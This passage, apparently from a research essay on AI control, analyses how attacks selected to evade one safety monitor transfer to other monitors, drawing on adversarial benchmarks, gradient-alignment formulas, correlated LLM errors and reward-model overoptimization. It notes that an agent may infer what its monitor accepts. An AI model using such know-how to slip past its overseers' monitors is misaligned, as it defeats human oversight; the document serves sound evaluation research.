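Language model researchers met the same problem when their models began to get nearly perfect scores on standard tests. They used a model to build harder tests, either by asking people to write questions that the model got wrong or by filtering an existing test to remove items that were easy for the model. We call this model the source model because it corresponds to the source monitor.

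In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied questions that people wrote to fool a model. A worker read a passage, wrote a question, and marked the words in the passage that answered it. The model then tried the question, and the researchers kept only questions it got wrong. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three source models of increasing strength: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. This procedure guaranteed that each source model gave an exactly correct answer to 0% of the questions in its own set.

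Bartolo and colleagues then retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The BiDAF copies answered an average of 11.6% of the test questions exactly right, compared with 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. Some of the original failures were therefore accidents of a single training run. They differ from variation between readings because asking the original model again would not have removed them.

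The copies still did badly, perhaps because the questions are hard for any model or because they exploit weaknesses that every copy of the source model shares. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa helps to separate these explanations. The table shows the share of questions each model answered exactly right after training only on ordinary questions, averaged over ten runs.

| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
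|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| Questions that beat BERT | 24.4% | 31.3% |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 17.3% | 16.1% |

Most of the fall is common to both models, so the questions are hard in general. But RoBERTa leads BERT by 6.9 points on the questions that beat BERT and trails it by 1.2 points on those that beat RoBERTa. With at most 1,000 questions in each set, that 1.2-point gap could easily be chance. The swing of about 8 points between the two sets is less likely to be chance, and it remains after averaging over ten training runs, so it looks like a stable difference between the two model families. Bartolo and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained both models on all the collected questions.

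Questions written against a model differ from ordinary ones because the writers tried to make them difficult and someone then discarded the attempts that failed. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) allows the two effects to be compared. The researchers randomly assigned workers either to write questions normally or to try to fool a model, with a bonus for each question that did. BERT and RoBERTa performed about equally well on the original validation questions, answering 73.3% and 73.5% exactly right.

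| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Written to fool BERT, and did | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Each model's score fell by only 3 or 4 points when the workers tried to write difficult questions. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT then reduced BERT's score to zero and removed about three quarters of what RoBERTa had left. RoBERTa had no part in choosing the questions, so its drop shows how strongly the two models' mistakes overlapped, as one would expect from models that learned the task from the same 23,100 examples. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, RoBERTa does no better than BERT (16.7 against 17.1). The score of a model closely related to the source model can thus fall nearly as far as the source model's.

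### Filtering a test with eighteen models in turn

The experiments on written questions involve few source models because paying people to write thousands of questions is expensive. Filtering an existing test is much cheaper. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 models on every filtered version.

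Their method, an adapted version of the AFLite algorithm, first trains the source model briefly on the task and converts each test item into the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. It then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data, represented the same way. It removes the test items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few items are left to remove. The first round usually removed more than half of a test. The 18 models evaluated on the filtered tests were trained separately, so a model evaluated on a test filtered with "itself" shared the source model's pretrained starting point but not its final weights.

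The filtered tests were much harder. On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest source model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of source model. Phang and colleagues attribute part of this instability to how close the scores were. On MNLI and a similar test, SNLI, the strongest filters left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could move a model several places. On the other two tests, which ask for common-sense reasoning, scores stayed well above chance and the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order kept changing.

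When models took tests filtered with themselves, nearly all of them dropped in the ranking, often by several places out of 18. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had almost no room to fall. Random reshuffling can't explain this, because it would have raised some models in the middle, and none rose. The drop is the selection effect from the correlation model, and it appeared on all four tests even though the source model and the tested model were trained separately.

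Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, an MNLI-style test that people wrote over three rounds. The source model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. None of the models tested had trained on ANLI. About half performed at chance on the first round, and nearly all did on the later rounds, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, however, scored markedly below chance.

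A model that knew nothing about the items would get about a third of them right by chance. To do much worse, it has to be wrong in a consistent way, and here the items had been chosen based on a closely related model's mistakes. But only two of the 18 models had served as source models for tests of this kind, so Phang and colleagues draw only weak conclusions from written tests.

### Humanity's Last Exam

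The best-known recent test of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), a collection of expert-level academic questions made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Their later account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes in detail how the questions were selected.

Before experts could submit a question, a program tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then narrowed these down, and 2,500 make up the public test.

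On the finished test, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These four models had been used to help choose the questions, so their scores would have been low whatever the gap between AI and human experts, though people often quoted figures like these as a measure of that gap. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They say the scores are above zero because models answer inconsistently and sometimes guess right, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

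In terms of the correlation model, the finished test measured each screening model a second time. The luck that disappeared on the second measurement accounted for about 3 to 8 percentage points. Nearly all the failures recurred, though one might have expected more variation between attempts from a model that reasons at length before it answers, such as o1. The scores alone don't show how many of these failures came from blind spots specific to these models and how many from questions that any model of the time would have failed.

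### When the failure is in the label

A model can also be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Nearly every model will fail a question with a wrong key, including models that answer it correctly, so a filter that keeps failed questions will keep nearly all of these while discarding most of the sound ones.

The HLE filter shows how strong this effect can be. If each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, and only 3% had wrong answer keys, then about 2,100 questions had wrong keys. If nearly all of these passed the check, they would have made up about 16% of the 13,000 survivors. The filter alone would have raised the rate of wrong keys fivefold before any reviewer saw a question. The prizes, of up to $5,000 per question, rewarded difficulty as well as quality.

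Audits found a similar error rate. The Decoder's article *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading, based on published research. When the test was put together, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check its accuracy.

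The makers' own figures are lower. They had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions, revised or removed questions with similar problems, and repeated the exercise on 200 more. This gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%, with an uncertainty of about 5 points either way because of the sample size. For biology, chemistry and health, a separate review with several experts per question found about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the difference between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many people have to agree that a key is wrong. Even the lower figure is too high to ignore in a test on which the first models scored under 10%.

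Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba published a more thorough revision, *HLE-Verified* (2026). They checked the problem and answer of all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143, and set aside 689 as uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the question was valid. The repairs covered many kinds of defect, including missing conditions and faulty notation, so not all 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answers.

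Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test. They gained 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. This suggests that on many of those questions, models were marked wrong because of errors in the test.

Zhai and colleagues had models attempt each question eight times and treated strong disagreement with the answer key as a sign of a possible error. Human experts made the final decisions, but focusing on questions where models lose marks will tend to find the errors that lowered their scores, and may miss wrong keys that happen to match the models' answers. This selection effect runs in the opposite direction and would make the revised scores, and therefore the gain, somewhat too high.

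For monitors, the equivalent of a wrong key is an "attack" that rewriting has made harmless, such as a password theft in which the agent never takes the password. The search keeps such a transcript because the monitor correctly gives it a low score.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 candidates have become harmless in this way and that the source monitor flags 1% of harmless transcripts. If it catches 90% of the real attacks, it misses 980 of them and also passes 198 of the harmless transcripts. The harmless transcripts are then 198 of its 1,178 apparent misses, or about 17%, though they were 2% of the candidates. If it catches 99% of the real attacks, it misses 98, and harmless transcripts make up 67% of its apparent misses. The better the source monitor, the larger the share of its apparent misses that are mistakes in the test. Failed attacks may still look more suspicious than ordinary work,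 which would lower these shares. If the monitor flagged half of them, the shares would be 9% and 51%.

Keeping only the lowest-scoring of 100 candidates can make this much worse. If each candidate has a 2% chance of having lost its harm, about 87% of tasks will have at least one harmless candidate (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). When a harmless candidate also gets the lowest score, it enters the test.

Stronger source models also tended to pick more doubtful items in the language tests. Bartolo and colleagues asked three other people to answer each question in their validation and test sets, and counted a question as answerable if at least one of them matched the intended answer. The share of answerable questions fell from 88.0% with BiDAF as the source model to 85.4% with BERT and 82.6% with RoBERTa. They discarded the unanswerable questions, so those questions don't explain the results in their comparison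 of BERT and RoBERTa.

In MNLI and SNLI, five people had labelled each item that Phang and colleagues filtered. The labellers agreed less often about the items that survived filtering, and agreement fell further as the source model got stronger. Items that the algorithm removed in its first round had consistently high agreement. Phang and colleagues point out that low agreement doesn't prove a label is wrong, because a sentence can be ambiguous, or hard enough that careful readers make mistakes. But a comparison of models on such items depends heavily on the labels that people dispute most.

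Harmless transcripts in an attack set distort a comparison of monitors in two ways. They make a monitor that wrongly flags some of them look better than one that doesn't. They can also make attacks appear to transfer between monitors. Two unrelated but competent monitors will both give low scores to a transcript in which nothing bad happens, and an evaluator who counts these as shared misses will conclude that the monitors have the same blind spots.

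### Why harder sets can still be worth having

The obvious reply is that a test nobody fails is useless, and that selection does find harder attacks. The evidence supports the second point. Phang and colleagues found that stronger source models lowered scores on all four tests, even for models unrelated to the source. The few exceptions were the very weakest models, which did slightly better on some tests as the source model got stronger.

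In the correlation model, selection can also make it easier to tell held-out monitors apart. For example, two held-out monitors might each have a correlation of 0.5 with the source monitor, with one catching 90% of unselected attacks and the other 99%. When the search keeps only the attack that the source monitor scores lowest out of every 100, they catch about 51% and 88.5%. The better monitor still scores higher, and the gap has grown from 9 percentage points to about 37, so an evaluator would need far fewer attacks to detect it.

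This works because both monitors are equally related to the source monitor. If the better one had a correlation of 0.9 with the source, its rate would be 56%, and most of the gap would be gone. If the correlation were slightly higher still, it would score worse than the other monitor. So the reply supports the claim that selected attacks are harder, but it supports a comparison between monitors only where evaluators have some reason to think that no monitor is much closer to the source than another. A comparison that includes the source monitor itself never meets that condition.

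HLE suggests how the two considerations can balance in practice. GPT-4o, which was used to screen the questions, scored 2.7%, while GPT-5, which came out after the test and was not used for screening, scored 25.3%. Newer models have since scored far higher. Escaping the screening seems to have raised scores little by itself. DeepSeek R1, which was also not used for screening, scored only 8.5% on the questions without images, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which is newer than any of the screening models, scored 7.8%. Neither did clearly better than o1, a screening model that scored 8.0%. Most of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o therefore probably reflects a real difference in ability, although the developers of models released after the test could also see its public questions.

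## Why attacks built on one detector also fool others

The selection effect is large when the source monitor and the scored monitor give similar scores to competing versions of the same attack, and small otherwise. The most developed explanation of what makes two detectors similar in this way comes from research on classifiers of digits, photographs and malware. This research includes a short formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over from one detector to another.

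### A formula for transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the formula for attacks that use gradients. It concerns a detector's loss, a number that rises as the detector gets closer to a mistake. For a monitor scoring an attack, the loss could be the negative of the suspicion score, so it rises as suspicion falls.

Describe the original input by a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel, and let the attacker add a change δ of length at most ε. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at x, and ĝ for the gradient of the source's loss. If the change is small, the target's loss follows roughly a straight line:

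ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g.

The dot product δ · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The attacker can't see g, so she picks the change that most increases the source's loss. That change points along ĝ and uses the full length allowed:

δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖,

where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Putting this δ into the first formula gives the increase in the target's loss:

ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ,

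where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who could see the target's gradient would point the change along g instead and get an increase of ε ‖g‖. The transferred attack therefore has a fraction cos θ of the direct attack's effect. This fraction is the gradient alignment of the two detectors. It is never above 1, so a transferred attack can beat a direct one only where the straight-line approximation fails.

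If ε = 1 and the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, a direct attack raises the target's loss by 5. If the source's gradient is (4, 3), the attacker's change is (0.8, 0.6), which raises the target's loss by 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. If the source's gradient is (4, −3), the change is (0.8, −0.6), and the target's loss changes by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Each attack raises its source's loss by 5, so success against the source doesn't show which attack will transfer.

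If two monitors score the same batch of small random variations of an input, with no preferred direction, the correlation ρ between their scores is also cos θ under the same approximation. This suggests that alignment can be estimated from ρ without computing any gradients.

The approximation holds for small changes, and for larger ones if the loss is close to linear. Rewriting a transcript is a larger change, and a language model's scores can't be expected to change linearly. The formula therefore helps explain why attacks transfer between monitors, but it can't predict a detection rate.

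### Vulnerability, alignment and variability

The length of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, measures how vulnerable the target is to small changes, regardless of the attack's source. A score on transferred attacks depends on both this vulnerability and the target's alignment with the source. Suppose one monitor has a gradient length of 5 and an alignment of 0.4, and another has a gradient length of 2 and an alignment of 1. With ε = 1, the transferred attack raises both losses by 2, so the monitors look equally robust. A direct attack would raise the first monitor's loss by 5 and the second's by only 2.

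Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the source's loss, which they measure as the variance of the loss at a given point over different training sets. When variability is high, an attack that reached a high loss may have exploited a chance feature of one training set. Such an attack can fail even against a copy of the source retrained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. Variability tends to be lower for classifiers with strong regularization, a penalty during training that favours smooth, simple functions. Strongly regularized classifiers should therefore make better sources. They also tend to have shorter gradients, which makes them harder targets.

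Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained source and target classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images, with a weakly and a strongly regularized version for each learning method. The table shows the results for the linear support vector machine, which separates the two digits with a flat boundary. The figures are averages over ten repetitions at the smallest of three limits on how much an attack could change an image.

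| Source | Target | Gradient alignment | Target's error, transferred attacks | Target's error, direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly regularized | Weakly regularized | 0.14 | 9% | 96% |
| Weakly regularized | Strongly regularized | 0.35 | 5% | 19% |
| Strongly regularized | Weakly regularized | 0.32 | 28% | 96% |
| Strongly regularized | Strongly regularized | 0.88 | 14% | 19% |

Dividing the transferred error by the direct error gives 0.09, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.74. Each ratio is a little below the corresponding alignment. The ratios rise with alignment, except that the second and third rows, whose alignments are nearly equal, are in reverse order. Across all pairs of classifiers that have gradients, the correlation between alignment and this ratio was 0.91.

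The source and target in the first row have the same design and differ only in their training images, yet the transferred attacks reveal almost none of the target's weakness. The second and third rows have nearly the same alignment but very different errors, because the weakly regularized target is far more vulnerable. How well attacks transfer from A to B is therefore a poor predictor of how well they transfer from B to A.

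An evaluator who attacked each classifier using a twin of the same design would measure error rates of 9% for the weakly regularized classifier and 14% for the strongly regularized one. She would then prefer the weakly regularized classifier, even though direct attacks fool it 96% of the time and the other only 19%. If she used the same source model to attack both, she would rank them correctly. But with the strongly regularized source, she would measure error rates of 28% and 14%, which greatly understate the difference under direct attack.

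Attacks transferred better when they were built on a strongly regularized model. In one set of tests that allowed larger changes to the input, attacks built on the strongly regularized version produced an average error of 69% across twelve targets, compared with 22% for attacks built on the weakly regularized version.

Random forests show how much the target's own weakness can matter. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which applies yes-or-no checks to single pixels in an image. Attacks built on almost any other classifier raised its error rate to around 50%, even under the smallest limit on changes to the image. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that checked whether a pixel's value was above 0.002. The attack had raised that value from 0 to 0.028, a change too small to matter to a person but enough to flip the result of the check.

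Their experiment on Android malware is closer to a monitor evaluation. The detectors read a list of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the suspicious web addresses it contains. The detection threshold was set to give a false positive rate of 0.5%. The attacks altered 1,000 malicious apps. To keep the malware working, the attacker could only add features, up to 30 of the 5,000 the detectors used. Attacks built on strongly regularized detectors again transferred better for all five learning methods, with p-values of 0.02 or less, though each test used only ten repetitions.

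Random forests were much more robust in the malware experiment. The attacker could change only a few features, and those changes were unlikely to mislead all the trees at once. So the same kind of detector can be easy or hard to fool, depending on what the attacker is allowed to change.

Advice about the best source model has not held up everywhere. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked commercial image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. For each of two tasks, they altered 200 images under 180 combinations of source and attack method, making 36,000 attacks per task. Sources of moderate depth sometimes worked better than both simpler and deeper ones, and no source architecture was best throughout. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier result, because Mao and colleagues measured complexity by layers and parameters instead of by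 the variability of the loss. They also concluded that similarity between models is not a well-defined concept, which is a problem for any evaluator who hopes to correct a monitor's score with a single measure of its similarity to the source.

### Sources that differ only by chance

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) tested how much a neural network's random starting weights affect the transfer of attacks. They trained 102 networks of the same design on the same small colour photographs, then used two as sources and 100 as targets. They built 10,000 attacks on each source, 100 for each of 100 photographs, using identical settings. They then compared each attack from one source with the matching attack from the other.

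The two attacks had the same outcome in 80% of cases, often because both failed. When Katzir and Elovici left out attacks that fooled no target from either source, the share of matching outcomes fell to 27%. Unrelated attacks with equal success rates would have the same outcome at least half the time, so the 27% probably covers only cases where at least one attack worked. On that reading, both attacks worked in about 7% of all cases, exactly one worked in 20%, and neither worked in 73%. Unrelated attacks with the same average success would both have worked in about 3%. The two sources therefore had something in common, but when an attack from one worked, its counterpart from the other usually failed.

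Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is of little use to an attacker who must not fail. An evaluator needs less certainty about each attack, because an average over many attacks varies less than a single outcome. But the average may rest on fewer independent cases than it appears to. In an experiment with one source and the same kind of photographs, attacks fooled a target 36% of the time on average. This success rate had a standard deviation of 0.45 over all 10,000 attacks but only 0.19 among attacks on the same photograph. With 100 photographs, those figures imply a 95% interval of about 8 percentage points on either side of the average. Treating the 10,000 attacks as independent would give less than 1 point. In a monitor evaluation, treating 100 variants of an attack on each of a few tasks as independent would also make the average look more precise than it is.

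The type of target mattered more than its resemblance to the source. Attacks built on a digit-recognition network fooled an average of 8% of 100 networks of the same design and 74% of 100 random forests. The correlation between an attack's success on the networks and its success on the forests was only 0.24. All these attacks were very close to the source's decision boundary, so they probably transferred between networks less well than attacks farther from it would.

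### Which sources transfer best in recent tests

Adversarial training makes a network more robust, but it also seems to make the network a better source of attacks that transfer to other networks. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of image networks on 2,000 photographs. The table shows the targets' accuracy, so a lower figure means attacks transferred better. Each figure is an average over 32 pairs of source and target.

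| Source of the attacks | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Which kind of target looks safer depends on the source network, the one used to build the attacks. The adversarially trained targets lead by 15 points when the source is an ordinary network but trail by 13 when it is adversarially trained. Part of that 13-point gap may come from mistakes on unaltered photographs, which adversarial training tends to make more common. Those mistakes can't explain why the same targets fall from 48% to 13% when only the source changes.

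Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features and so share weaknesses. They used one attack method and a generous limit on how much it could change the input, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. If the effect holds more widely, monitors that developers have hardened in the same way could share weaknesses that attacks built on an unhardened monitor would miss.

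Network intrusion detectors, which classify internet traffic records as normal or malicious, provide a test on data other than images. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used one neural network to build eight types of attack, then tested them on fifteen detectors, including that network. The average detection rate fell from 87% on unaltered malicious records to 67% on a mixture of unaltered and altered ones. The loss ranged from 6 to 36 percentage points.

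About 47% of the malicious records in the mixture were altered, so we can estimate how many of the altered records each detector caught. The last column of the table gives these estimates for five detectors.

| Detector | Unaltered attacks caught | Altered attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network used as the source | 92% | 18% |
| Another, simpler neural network | 91% | 68% |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% |
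| LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees | 98% | 75% |
| Linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical method | 43% | 28% |

Here, a detector's similarity to the source was a poor guide to whether the altered attacks would fool it. The other neural network caught 68% of them, while the random forest, which works very differently, caught 29%. The drop in a detector's rate is also misleading on its own. On the mixture, the rate fell 7 points for linear discriminant analysis and 32 for the random forest, yet the two caught about the same share of altered attacks.

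LightGBM's lead is less certain because the detectors had different false positive rates. The published figures imply that LightGBM flagged about 6% of normal traffic, while the random forest and the simpler neural network each flagged about 1%. The attacks also altered numerical summaries of the traffic instead of the traffic itself, so some of the altered records may describe traffic that no attacker could produce.

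Combining detectors did not remove the weaknesses they shared. Alatawi combined nine of the strongest detectors in three ways, including a majority vote. The combinations missed between 52% and 60% of the altered attacks, compared with 56% for the average single detector.

### Shared errors in language models

Evaluators can rarely use gradients to compare monitors built on language models, because text input doesn't change in small continuous steps and many models are available only through a service that returns answers. Evaluators can still check which mistakes two models share, and researchers have measured this on thousands of multiple-choice questions.

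Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, look only at questions that both models get wrong. Their measure is

agreement when both err = questions where both choose the same wrong answer / questions where both are wrong.

When two models on the public leaderboard Helm both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, on average across pairs drawn from 71 models. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average across pairs drawn from 349 models was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

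Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that two models are similar, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even models with nothing in common would tend to pick the tempting ones. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. Without that, it can't distinguish monitors that share many missed attacks from monitors that share few. A monitor can be wrong about an attack only by missing it, so two monitors' agreement when both err would be 100% whether they shared two misses or two hundred.

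A measure that does carry over to monitors has to count how often they are wrong together. It also has to correct for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose such a measure, which they call CAPA. It compares the observed agreement, c_obs, with the agreement c_exp that one would expect from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

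κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. For questions with k options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to the options, so two models that are nearly tied between the same two options count as similar even if their final answers differ.

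For a monitor that either flags or misses an attack, k = 2. Suppose two monitors each catch 180 of 200 attacks that were selected without a monitor's feedback, and 12 attacks get past both. They agree on 184 attacks, so c_obs is 0.92. Unrelated monitors with the same catch rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the attacks, so κ = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Although raw agreement is only 10 percentage points higher than it would be for unrelated monitors, 12 of the 20 attacks that the first monitor misses also get past the second, instead of 2.

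### Developer, base architecture and capability

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, depending on the models' characteristics. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and base architectures agreed in about 40% of these cases, 27 percentage points more than random choice would produce. Sharing a developer added 6.6 points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Together, these effects are only about half as large as the 27-point gap, so choosing a monitor from another company removes only part of the overlap in errors.

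Accuracy made more difference on Helm. Sharing a developer added 2.2 points there, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 74% of the time, up from 60%. The same increase in accuracy added only 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again made more similar errors, but the effect of sharing a developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

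Models with different names and developers can also be closely related. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong (about 22% of all questions). Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. An evaluator who used one as the source monitor and the other as an independent held-out monitor would probably be testing near-duplicates.

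Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, after correcting for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its own group from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture may not make the mistakes much more varied. These are correlations, and the models are now around two years old. If the trend has continued, today's monitors share more errors than these figures suggest.

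Models from different companies also seem to share a bias in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average. The errors of any two models also had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, but this is weaker evidence of a common bias. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so both models' errors include the same outcome, which raises the correlation even for unrelated forecasters. For example, if half the events happen and two forecasters answer 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86.

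If an agent runs on the same model as its monitor, experiments with models as graders give some idea of how well that model could stand in for the monitor. Kim and colleagues found that graders tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, which especially favours models from the same developer. In one case from Goel and colleagues' work, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine graders in that work favoured models similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy.

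An agent may therefore have some idea of what its monitor will accept without seeing a score. But grading exam answers is a different task from looking for harm in a transcript.

### From ordinary mistakes to missed attacks

None of these figures measures how much two models' errors overlap under attack. Exam questions cover ordinary situations, while an attacker searches for unusual inputs that a particular detector handles badly. Two models might make the same mistakes about chemistry but miss different kinds of disguised code. The reverse is possible too.

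The classifier experiments give reason to doubt that agreement on ordinary inputs predicts whether attacks transfer. The two weakly regularized digit classifiers each misread only about 3% of unaltered images, so they must have agreed on at least 94%. But their gradient alignment was only 0.14, and attacks built on one rarely fooled the other. Neural networks and random forests are much less alike, yet most of the attacks Katzir and Elovici built on a neural network also fooled random forests.

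What a monitor misses depends on its underlying model, but also on its instructions, the parts of the transcript it receives and its threshold. Multiple-choice scores don't reflect those last three, so two monitors on the same model may differ more than their scores suggest. Copied instructions may also give monitors the same gap even when their models differ.

Counting shared misses on actual attack transcripts, as in the example with 200 attacks, comes closer to what an evaluator needs to measure, because it would include the effects of the instructions and the threshold. But detectors that fail together on the kind of attack sampled may not fail together on another kind. In Alatawi's tests, three of the eight attack types had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors, while two others averaged about 50%. Griffin and colleagues found that a monitor's measured miss rate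 depends heavily on which attack policy (the procedure for generating attacks) the evaluator picks.

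## How the amount of search changes what carries over

In the correlation model, selecting each attack from n candidates lowers a held-out monitor's average score by ρ·c(n) standard deviations. The factor c(n) grows slowly, from 1.54 for 10 candidates to 3.24 for 1,000. If ρ = 0.5, a held-out monitor that catches 90% of unselected attacks catches about 71% of attacks selected from 10 candidates per task, 51% from 100, 35% from 1,000 and 23% from 10,000.

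In that model, more search against the source monitor always makes the attacks harder for the held-out monitor to catch too. Research on a closely related problem suggests that, past some point, further search may instead produce attacks that the held-out monitor catches more easily.

### A proxy score and a gold score

A related problem arises when developers train language models using a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Developers use the scores to pick or reinforce the language model's answers, but the scores only approximate what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of selecting too strongly for high scores.

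"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgements are expensive. This model's score is the gold score. The researchers used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. The score from one of these smaller models is a proxy score. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the answer with the highest proxy score and check its gold score.

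Here the proxy corresponds to the source monitor, the gold model to a held-out monitor, and a high reward to a low suspicion score. The analogy is imperfect because the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, whereas two monitors may have been trained on quite different data.

As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, and this curve fitted it well:

R(d) = d(α − βd).

R is how much higher the average gold score is than for unselected answers, in standard deviations. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and β was smaller for larger proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000.

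The remaining quantity, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. To calculate it, rank all possible answers by proxy score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. An unselected answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes an answer at rank u more likely by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected answers:

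KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this widely used formula is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence. It is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

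Long transcripts rarely repeat word for word, but ties can cause a similar problem when a monitor gives whole-number scores. If 5% of candidates score 0 and the search picks among them at random, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 20, or about 3.0, whereas the formula gives 5.91 for 1,000 candidates.

The table applies the formula with α = 1 and two values of β. These constants are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

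| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | Gain if β = 0 (equal to d) | Gain if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

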